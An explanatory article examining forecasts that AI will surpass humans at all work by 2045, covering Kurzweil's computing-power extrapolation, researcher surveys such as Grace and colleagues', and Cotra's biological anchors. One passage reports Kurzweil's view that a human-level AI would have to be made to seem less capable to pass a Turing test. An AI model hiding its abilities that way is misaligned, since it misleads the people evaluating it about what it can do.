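# Forecasts that AI will surpass humans at everything by 2045 and fully automate industries: their basis, their record and the economics

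## What is being predicted for 2045

People who predict that artificial intelligence (AI) will outdo humans at every kind of work, and that whole industries will then run without workers, usually give a date in the 2040s. The best-known date, 2045, comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave it in a 2005 book and kept to it in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). Surveys of AI researchers have produced dates close to 2045, and economists have modelled what would happen to growth and wages if machines could do all work.

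Newspaper readers tend to encounter these forecasts together. In November 2026, an article on ViveUSA, a Spanish-language news site, gave three years for when machines might surpass humanity. It cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers for a 50% chance that machines can beat people at every possible task by 2047. Under a subheading about the year AI could replace all human jobs, it gives a 50% chance that every human occupation can be automated by 2116. The third year is 2045, which the article gives as Kurzweil's approximate date for the "technological singularity", a hypothetical moment when AI surpasses human abilities and might start building new versions of itself.

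The three years are forecasts for three different events, not a single forecast that AI will surpass humans and take their jobs around 2045. Some are also more recent than others. The two survey dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports an October 2023 survey of researchers. The survey's next round, sent out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, moved the date for tasks to 2042 and the date for occupations to 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

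### Being able to do a job and doing it

The popular claim has three parts: machines will be able to do every task better than people, they will reach that ability by 2045, and industries will actually run without workers. The third part, which is about the economy, does not follow from the other two.

Grace and colleagues instructed their respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", that is, to predict when machines could do a job, not when people would use them to do it. The survey counts all labour as automatable once machines "could be built" that do each occupation better and more cheaply than people, even if nobody has built them. Every worker in the world could therefore still be employed when the last occupation meets that test.

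For an industry to replace all its workers after that, someone has to make the machines in large numbers, and firms have to buy them and rearrange their work around them. Regulators have to allow the machines to do jobs that need a licence, and customers have to accept the result. A low price would help with all of this, but answers to a question about feasibility don't show how long it would take.

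The ViveUSA article correctly describes 2116 as a date for what is technically possible, but it explains the gap between 2047 and 2116 by saying that jobs will not all vanish as soon as machines surpass humans. That is true, but it cannot explain the gap, because both dates are estimates of feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also misreads the 2116 estimate, describing it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which the question's wording rules out. Grace and colleagues think some of their respondents may have read the question that way.

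Beliefs about ability and beliefs about its consequences are separate things, and a survey can measure them separately. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. Among US workers, 5% did. Yet in both groups the people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups were far apart on what AI will be able to do and close together on what that would mean for employment. (These are expectations, of course, and both groups could be wrong about the link.)

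Experts who forecast AI's economic effects directly also tend to predict something milder than the full automation of industries. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports on a survey of tech workers, economists and professional forecasters. Under their fastest scenarios for AI by 2030, US growth could rise to levels not seen since the Second World War, while labour force participation, the share of adults in work or looking for it, falls.

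### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil expects AI to match people well before 2045, although readers often take that as his date for it. Since 1999 he has predicted that a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. In a Turing test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and try to tell which is which. He thinks a machine at that level would already be far beyond the best humans in most fields. Its makers would have to make it seem less capable in some areas, since a program that solved any maths problem instantly would give itself away. According to the publisher's summary on the book's cover, AI will become "superintelligent" during the 2030s.

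Kurzweil predicts that by 2045 technology will have extended human intelligence "many millions-fold", a change he calls the Singularity. He borrows the word from physics as a metaphor for change too large for present-day minds to take in, and does not claim that anything becomes infinite. During the 2030s, he expects, technology will connect the upper layers of the human brain to computers in the cloud, and the artificial part of each mind will then keep growing. He is not forecasting an economy without workers. He thinks automation will hurt many workers along the way, but he describes the AI of the 2030s as an extension of ourselves and denies that people are ultimately in competition with it. He bases the date on an extrapolation of how much computing power a dollar buys.

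Some press reports give Kurzweil's dates correctly. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, gave 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merger. ViveUSA put human-level AI about sixteen years later than Kurzweil does and left out the merger.

Kurzweil's nearest answer to the question the researchers were asked is 2029 or some time in the 2030s, a decade or more before their date of 2047. Mistakenly comparing the researchers' date with his 2045 forecast makes it look as though he and a few thousand researchers independently reached the same answer.

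### What the terms mean

The 2047 date is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2116 date is for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Taken literally, the two definitions nearly coincide, since an occupation more or less consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues call the gap of about seventy years between the survey's two dates surprising and say they do not know what accounts for it.

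Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term. It means, roughly, AI that matches people across most or all intellectual work, but people set different thresholds for it, and their forecast dates depend on the threshold. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI by that definition already existed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report on a forecasting panel, uses a far stricter definition, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Someone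 could consistently believe that AGI already exists by the first definition and is decades away by the second.

In the same Cybernews poll, superintelligence meant a system well beyond the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields, and 5.9% of the researchers thought it existed too. HLMI is a lower standard in one respect, because a machine only slightly better than human workers would qualify. The typical respondent to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years after HLMI.

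An intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, is a process that might lead to superintelligence quickly. A machine that beats people at all intellectual work also beats them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it stayed sufficiently controllable, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out. Grace and colleagues quantify the idea as a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Programs that propose and test changes to their own code already exist, but they are far from an explosion, which needs each round of improvement to speed up the next.

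Much nearer dates also appeared in November. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, wrote under a headline in which experts say that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its update that month "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All"; *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists it among its references. In August, three members of the group had forecast a narrower event. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated when there would be an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The gap between 2027 and 2047 comes partly from disagreement about the pace of progress and partly from the fact that the forecasts concern different events, since AI could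 transform software research without being able to do physical work.

### Wiring a house, replacing a surgeon

One task in the survey by Grace and colleagues is installing the electrical wiring in a new home. A system could meet either definition of AGI above without being able to do this. HLMI covers every task, so it requires machines that can wire houses better and more cheaply than electricians do.

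For single tasks such as wiring a house, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could get it done in under a year if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether a lab would choose to. House wiring could therefore count as feasible even if no robot had ever wired a house and no lab planned to build one that could.

Forecasts that set a lower standard than HLMI give earlier dates. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI on thousands of text-based work tasks. They project that, if recent trends persist, AI will complete most such tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. Success means work of "minimally sufficient quality", which is less than HLMI demands, and the tasks exclude physical work.

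Surgeon is one of the four occupations that Grace and colleagues asked about by name. A machine that stitches more neatly than any human would automate one of a surgeon's tasks. To automate the occupation, machines would also have to decide whether to operate, handle unexpected problems during surgery, and do the whole job more cheaply than human surgeons. That could happen for surgery long before it happened for everything else, so the occupation could become fully automatable while HLMI and FAOL were both still far off. Human surgeons might still be doing every operation at that point, because hospitals had not bought the machines or regulators had not approved them.

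Both definitions also tell respondents to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. A court that wants human jurors will not seat a machine, even if it weighs evidence better than people do, but under the surveys' rules this does not delay HLMI or FAOL. Every occupation could therefore count as "fully automatable" while people still served as jurors and in other roles where others specifically want a human. Respondents have to judge how far the exclusion extends. For example, a patient may want a person to break bad news, and each respondent must decide whether that is part of a surgeon's job or one of the parts to ignore.

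### Reading a 50% date

The year in the headline is one point on a curve that shows, for every year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains how analysts produce the curve. Each respondent pairs a few years with probabilities. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, then combine these curves into one. The 50% date is the year in which the combined curve reaches one half.

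In the forecast from Grace and colleagues, "2047" means that HLMI is as likely to come after 2047 as before it. That date is no more the researchers' prediction than any other point on the curve, which also gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. The curve for FAOL reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. In an older poll, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the typical respondent gave the poll's version of high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050, but a 90% chance only by 2075. A combined curve can also obscure disagreement among respondents. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the surveys, notes that individuals disagreed a lot.

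Many forecasts also carry a condition that headlines tend to omit. The HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A researcher who thinks a major war or other disaster might derail science should give a later date without that assumption. The FAOL question had no such instruction.

Other conditions can lower the probability attached to a date. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel for the year of AGI on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. Suppose a forecaster gives that condition an 80% chance of being met and, if it is met, a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2050. The forecaster's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so it would be wrong to quote 2050 as their 50% date.

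The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows the technology down. Some forecasters state this assumption. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction from AI at 70% within three years, in a world with no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. More often, a forecast extends a trend and leaves the assumption unstated. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. If governments or companies did this, a forecast that assumed no slowdown could miss its date even if it was right about the technology.

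## The extrapolation from computing power behind the 2045 date

Kurzweil arrives at 2045 by estimating when the computers built in a single year will perform a billion times as many calculations per second as all human brains combined. His reasoning is mostly multiplication and takes up little more than a page of his 2005 book.

### A billion times every brain

The calculation starts from price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that this doubles about every year, and that a computer would need about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do the work of all the regions of a human brain. Matching the brains of ten billion people, somewhat more than are alive today, would therefore take about 10²⁶ calculations per second.

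AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the remaining steps page by page. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world was spending over $10¹¹ a year on computing when he wrote, and he expected $10¹² by 2030. That is 10⁹ times $1,000, so one year's spending would add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to the capacity of all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so the same $10¹² would add 10³⁵ in a year, a billion times that capacity.

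By Kurzweil's figures, machines match the computing capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s. He thought they would be more useful than brains of equal capacity because they can share skills, remember accurately and run at full power all day. He still did not call this the Singularity, because he thought the expansion of intelligence would be profound enough only when machines had a billion times humanity's capacity.

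AI Impacts could find no reason for choosing a billion. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay written for the book's twentieth anniversary, also finds no reason to prefer it to a million or a trillion. The number might serve as an upper bound, a point by which something drastic should surely have happened. In that case 2045 would be the latest date for the event rather than the expected one, but Kurzweil doesn't present it that way.

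The book also gives two slightly different dates. In its appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil fits a formula to twentieth-century computers. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula gives 10¹⁶, the equivalent of one human brain, in 2023 and 10²⁶ in 2049. For 2045 it gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴, which is forty times too little. That discrepancy is small by the standards of the subject, since it amounts to about five doublings, or four years in a forecast made forty years ahead. The formula is useful mainly because it shows how fast Kurzweil needed prices to fall.

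### Fifty-six doublings, and thirty-seven to go

Kurzweil writes in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book, that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and buys half a trillion now, after adjusting for inflation. That is about a 7 × 10¹⁶-fold increase, or 56 doublings, over roughly 84 years, which is one doubling every 18 months.

Half a trillion per dollar is 5 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. To reach 10²⁶, that number has to grow another 200 billion times, which takes between 37 and 38 more doublings. Fitting them in by 2045 means one every seven months, more than twice as fast as the average since 1939. At 18 months each they take another 56 years, and $1,000 buys 10²⁶ in about 2080. (In 2005 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10⁴² by 2080.)

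His starting figure varies. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he says that his chart ends with a Google computer at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, and that the half-trillion figure belongs to a newer Nvidia chip. The New Republic's *The Prophet* gives the total increase as 20 quadrillion times, which matches the Google computer. On the radio programme Science Friday, he paired the lower endpoint with the larger increase, which is inconsistent. The difference matters little, because starting from the Google computer moves the 2080 date back by only a few years.

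Other researchers' measurements make the gap wider. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022), published by the research group Epoch AI, lists the speeds and prices of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Most AI developers use this type of chip. Calculations per second per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years across the whole set, and about every 2.1 years for the chips popular in machine learning. Some of the difference from Kurzweil's figures probably comes from what counts as a calculation. The paper compares chips on one standard number format, while recent AI chips owe much of their speed to less precise arithmetic on shorter numbers.

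Starting from half a trillion per dollar in 2024, each pace gives a different year for Kurzweil's threshold:

| Time per doubling | Where the pace comes from | Year $1,000 buys 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | What a 2045 date requires | 2045 |
| 12 months | Kurzweil's description of the trend in 2005 | about 2061 |
| 16 months | Kurzweil's description of the trend in 2024 | about 2074 |
| 18 months | Average of Kurzweil's data since 1939 | about 2080 |
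| 25 months | Machine-learning graphics processors, 2006–2021 | about 2102 |
| 30 months | All graphics processors, 2006–2021 | about 2118 |

If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, $1,000 will buy nearly 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2045, about one ten-millionth of the target. Greater spending can't close that gap. Kurzweil assumed spending of a trillion dollars a year, and the whole world economy produces a little over a hundred trillion, so spending all of it on computers would make up a factor of only about a hundred.

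Kurzweil's date for his earlier milestone, when a trillion dollars buys one humanity's worth of computation, is much closer to the trend. It requires $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷, which at 18 months per doubling happens around 2035, only a few years after he expected. By 2045 a year's spending would add about eighty humanities' worth. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ per $1,000 as much more likely for 2045 than 10¹⁹, which would mean that progress in price-performance nearly stops. Even on the steady trend, computing becomes enormously cheap but still falls short of Kurzweil's 2045 forecast by a factor of ten million.

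### A growth rate that grows

Kurzweil would object to extrapolating at a constant 18 months, because the doubling time gets shorter. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) reported that computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. If that pattern continued, a doubling every seven months in the 2030s would be unremarkable. His 2005 formula includes this shortening and implies a doubling time of about 14 months in 2005, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2045.

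He also proposes an explanation for the pattern. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so each advance speeds up the next. And as computing becomes better value, people invest more in improving it, which adds a second source of growth.

The appendix turns this into equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing speed that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. He then adds the resources devoted to computing, N, which themselves grow exponentially as c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows at the rate

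dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) W

and the solution is an exponential of an exponential. The doubling time keeps shrinking for as long as the equation holds.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge never gets harder to find. If engineers instead make the easy improvements first, so that progress rises only with the square root of existing knowledge (dW/dt is proportional to N√W), then W eventually grows like e^(2c₄t). This is exponential growth again, with a constant doubling time, even though spending is still rising exponentially. Both models include feedback and growing budgets, so choosing between them requires data.

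Kurzweil's own data have moved towards steady exponential growth. In 2001 he reported plotting 49 machines on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and finding a curve that bent upwards. On Science Friday he described the same kind of chart as a straight line. In his 2024 book he calls it roughly straight and gives the current doubling time as about sixteen months, up from the one year he reported in 2001. He also writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, whereas his 2005 formula implied an increase of roughly 200,000 times by 2023.

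Growth has accelerated somewhat, as he predicted. If the 11,200-fold increase ends at the same Google computer as his chart, the doubling time averaged 19 or 20 months before 2005 and 16 months afterwards, which is still far above seven months.

For a while, outside evidence fit Kurzweil's forecast better. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites a 2011 estimate by two researchers of the total information-processing capacity of the world's machines. That capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold over the seven after that. Extending this trend to the mid-2040s would give Kurzweil's figure of 10³⁵. But the estimate covers all the machines people bought, so the growth reflects rising spending as well as falling prices, and the data stop in 2007.

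Kurzweil also claims that technology in general is accelerating, with the overall rate of progress doubling every decade. The same essay tests this against US productivity, which should reflect every kind of innovation. Productivity rose 112% between 1950 and 1984 and 73% between 1985 and 2019. Productivity statistics may miss much of what computers do for people, but the omission would have to be very large to hide a rate of progress that had doubled three times.

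One objection to the extrapolation is that any exponential has to end. Kurzweil accepts this for each technology, and in 2001 he predicted that Moore's law, the regular shrinking of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019. But he counts integrated circuits as the fifth method of computing to deliver exponential growth, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and expects a sixth to take over. He sees plenty of physical room for further growth, calculating that a cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuitry would be a hundred million times more powerful than a brain.

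This is a decent reply to people who think progress will end with Moore's law. His own trend line did continue past 2019, on specialised AI chips. But the argument gives little support to the 2045 date, because a trend can slow down long before it reaches a physical limit. Moore's law slowed in its first decade. According to an article in Scientific American, Gordon Moore observed transistor density doubling every 12 months in the mid-1960s, and by the mid-1970s he put the doubling time at 24 months. The 2045 date requires each new method to be faster than the last for two decades.

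In *When Humans & Machines Merge*, the journalist Kushner describes asking Kurzweil whether he could be wrong about the Singularity. After some thought, Kurzweil conceded that it might take a few years longer.

### From a billionfold to a millionfold

Kurzweil writes in the 2024 book that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". Neither of his dates has changed, but he now predicts a smaller increase in intelligence. In 2005 he predicted that the intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, and in a 2009 interview, Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he still spoke of expanding the intelligence of the whole civilisation a billionfold. In the 2024 book the multiple is in the millions, and in his summary it is a million.

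The billion compares one year's new machines with all living brains, whereas the million is how many times each person's mind is forecast to grow by connecting to computers. For a rough comparison, if ten billion people each had a million brains' worth of extra computation, at 10¹⁶ per brain, the total would be 10³², a thousand times less than the 10³⁵ figure from 2005.

A thousandfold difference is ten doublings, which take fifteen years at 18 months each. The smaller Singularity therefore moves the steady-trend date forward from about 2080 to about 2065, which is closer to 2045 but still well after it. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, the new book also makes no numerical forecast of how much computing a given sum will buy, the step that originally produced the 2045 date. That date still comes from a 2005 calculation, which he has not publicly redone with his newer numbers.

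### Understanding the brain, or not needing to

This extrapolation covers only hardware, and even a fast computer needs suitable software to act intelligently. Kurzweil has never denied this. He said that by 2005 most informed people accepted his hardware forecast and the debate had shifted to the algorithms.

Kurzweil's plan was to copy the algorithms from the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling about every year, researchers already had mathematical models of a couple of dozen brain regions, and he thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. By 2009 he was predicting that the work would be finished in 2029. AI Impacts pointed out that he argues that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially but never measures it in a way that shows it will be complete when the hardware is ready.

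Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the same point in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that software as capable as a person requires a scientific theory of how human thinking works, and that such theories don't advance exponentially, even if computer speed does. They called the obstacle a "complexity brake". The more biologists learn about a living system, the more special cases and unexpected layers they find, so each further step takes more work than the last.

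Kurzweil answered Allen and Greaves within days, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011). He argued that the brain can't be as complicated as they suggested, because the instructions for growing one have to fit in the human genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, with perhaps half of it concerned with the brain. That is a large program, but people write programs of that size. In his account, the brain's trillions of connections come from repeating a modest number of designs many times and letting experience adjust them.

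The genome argument does limit how much design there is to discover, and Allen and Greaves have no good answer to it. But the length of a solution is a poor guide to how long it takes to find. Many mathematical proofs that fill a few pages took centuries to find. The genome also works inside a developing embryo, and someone who has the sequence still needs to know what the embryo does with it.

Allen and Greaves were right about the state of neuroscience. In 2024 researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is only the start of a working model. Nobody has built the models Kurzweil expected by the mid-2020s.

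Neither side had allowed for the possibility that understanding the brain might not matter much. The AI systems of the 2020s can hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, and nobody built them by reverse-engineering a brain. Engineers set up large networks of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, and adjust them automatically using huge amounts of data. In 2005 Kurzweil had presented understanding the brain as the route to the software, but in his 2024 book he says a key advantage of this approach is that it can solve problems without anyone understanding them.

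This helps his forecast more than it hurts it. If capable software comes mainly from running a training process on enough computers, computing power is a better guide to AI progress than it would be if researchers first needed a theory of the mind. But the success of recent AI doesn't support the argument he made in 2005. His forecast may come true through a method he didn't predict, and he based his timetable on a different method.

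### How many calculations a brain performs

The estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for each brain is the other weak point. Kurzweil acknowledged estimates a hundred times lower. In the appendix he also calculated that simulating the important details of every neuron would take 10¹⁹ (10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 10² signals per second × 10³ calculations per signal). The 10¹⁶ figure assumes that a program can reproduce what a brain region does without copying how each cell does it. On Science Friday he said he had estimated that matching what people can do would take about a trillion (10¹²) calculations per second, so his own figures span seven orders of magnitude.

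Joe Carlsmith made the most careful attempt to narrow this down in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He used several methods with different weaknesses. One adds up the computation that neurons and their connections seem to perform. Another starts with the computing power needed to imitate a part of the nervous system that engineers can already reproduce, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third sets an upper limit based on the brain's energy use, since certain operations require a minimum amount of energy and the brain runs on only about 20 watts.

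Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ calculations per second would be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. He considered figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ reasonable. Kurzweil's number falls within that range, near the upper end.

Each factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take five years at 18 months per doubling, so the range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spreads any date based on it over about twenty years. At the 2005 pace of one doubling a year, the spread would be about thirteen years. Kurzweil is right that exponential growth limits how much bad inputs change the date, but they change it more when growth is slower.

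A few critics propose that microtubules, which are structures inside neurons, perform quantum computations that no count of signals would capture. *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints Kurzweil's reply that no evidence supports this, and that if it turned out to be true, engineers could build quantum computers too.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, made a much more thorough attempt to derive a date from brains and computer prices. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), makes a basic improvement to Kurzweil's method by accounting for training, the process that produces an AI's program and on which modern developers spend heavily. Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ is the computing power needed to run a mind whose program already exists. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world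 about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Nobody knows, so she used several quantities from biology as rough guides, or anchors. The smallest is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ calculations per second for about a billion seconds, or thirty-odd years, that comes to 10²⁴ calculations. The largest is the computation of all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, which she put at around 10⁴¹. For the estimates in between, she started with an artificial network about as powerful as a brain and worked out how much data it would need.

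Those middle estimates depend on how long the system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A program predicting the next word of a text gets feedback immediately. One learning to run a company might have to act for months first, and each round of feedback would then require millions of times more computation. Cotra treated short, medium and long delays as separate cases.

She weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it. The weights included 5% for the human lifetime, 10% for evolution and 65% for the three network cases together, and she reserved 10% in case none of the anchors was enough. Combining them gives a single probability distribution over the amount of computation required with 2020 methods.

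The last step converts amounts of computation into years. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that developers would spend increasing amounts on their largest training runs, up to 1% of US economic output. Together, these assumptions determine the largest training run somebody could afford in any given year. If that is 10³² calculations in some year, and the distribution, adjusted for better algorithms, gives a 40% chance that 10³² is enough, then the chance of transformative AI being affordable by that year is 40%. Repeating this for every year gives a curve of the probability over time.

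Cotra's curve crossed 50% at around 2050, close to Kurzweil's date and the surveys' dates. In *Two-Year Update on My Personal AI Timelines* (2022), she moved her own 50% date to around 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from about 15% to about 35%. She had come to think that AI only needed to be good enough to automate much of AI research, and that cheap training with quick feedback might be enough to get there.

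Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. People have known the relevant facts about brains for decades, and forecasters such as the roboticist Hans Moravec used them to arrive at different dates. Yudkowsky also thought that the decisive advances would be new methods, which could reduce the required computation by an amount that a forecast based on steadily halving costs would miss.

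Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the framework as a way to set rough limits, not to pick out a year. He thought it could show that anyone sure transformative AI is more than a century away needs to explain why even very large amounts of computation won't be enough.

That seems about right, and it is a much weaker use than people usually make of the 2050 date. The anchors range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ calculations, so the forecast depends mostly on how they are weighted, which is Cotra's judgement. The lowest anchor, the number of calculations a brain performs in thirty years, has already had a rough test. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, around twenty times that number, to train GPT-4, released in 2023. GPT-4 was a remarkable system, but it did not bring about anything like an industrial revolution. Cotra had given that anchor a weight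 of only 5%, so the result barely changes her forecast, but it is evidence against expecting human-level AI simply because computers have caught up with the brain.

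## Surveys of AI researchers and the dates they gave

Cotra's forecast rests largely on one person's judgement, while surveys draw on that of hundreds or thousands of people who work on AI. Survey results depend on who received an invitation, who replied, and how high a standard the question set for machines.

### Polls of a few dozen, then a few hundred

The British AI researcher Donald Michie ran one of the first such polls in 1972. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near machine intelligence, how long it would take computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Very few said ten years or less. Most chose twenty years, fifty years or more than fifty, which meant 1992, 2022 or later.

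In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups and got 170 replies from about 550 people. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a lower standard than the one later surveys used for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 across all respondents and ranged from 2040 to 2050 among the groups.

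Only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. The rest came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and from the Greek association for AI. People who attend a conference on general AI presumably think it is achievable, so you would expect them to give earlier dates. Their median was 2040, against 2050 for the most-cited authors, though with groups this small the gap could be due to chance.

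The survey answers in Müller and Bostrom's 2016 chapter are more than a decade old, though a copy that went online in August 2025 could be mistaken for a recent survey.

AI Impacts began its own series of surveys in 2016, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round. The surveyors wrote to 1,634 researchers with papers at the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, rather than approaching people at specialist meetings. They received 352 replies, a response rate of 21%. Because they worked from a published list of authors, they couldn't pick people whose views they liked, and they could count how many didn't answer.

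These researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the median answers were a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 years and 90% within 200. The combined curve for FAOL reaches 50% in 2138, a little later than the median answer. It is based on answers from just 97 people, because the surveyors gave each person only some of the questions.

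Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, used Müller and Bostrom's definition to survey other groups in early 2017. The 200 respondents who had published papers at AI conferences gave an even chance of reaching that standard by 2061, and 101 robotics researchers gave 2065. Both dates are more than twenty years later than the 2040 date in Müller and Bostrom's poll, probably partly because many of that poll's respondents came from meetings about general AI. Walsh also surveyed 548 members of the public, mostly readers of an online article about AI, who expected it sooner, in 2039.

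In 2018 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people attending three AI conferences and collected 165 replies. They asked when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid for, at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of reaching 90% of these tasks by 2043 and 99% by 2068.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors again in 2019, and 296 answered the forecasting questions. These researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That threshold is close to the 90% in Gruetzemacher's question, but the date is close to the one AI Impacts had obtained for machines that do everything. Perhaps people who see only one definition answer from a general sense of when AI will match humans, without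 thinking much about whether the threshold is 90% or 100%.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

AI Impacts repeated its survey in the summer of 2022. This time the surveyors wrote to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. About 17% replied, 738 people in all. Their even-chance dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL. (Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI, which was the original result. As Grace and colleagues explain, small changes to their code and data cleaning later moved it by a year.)

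The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year in six years, even though GPT-3 was released and AI systems beat the best human Go players during that time.

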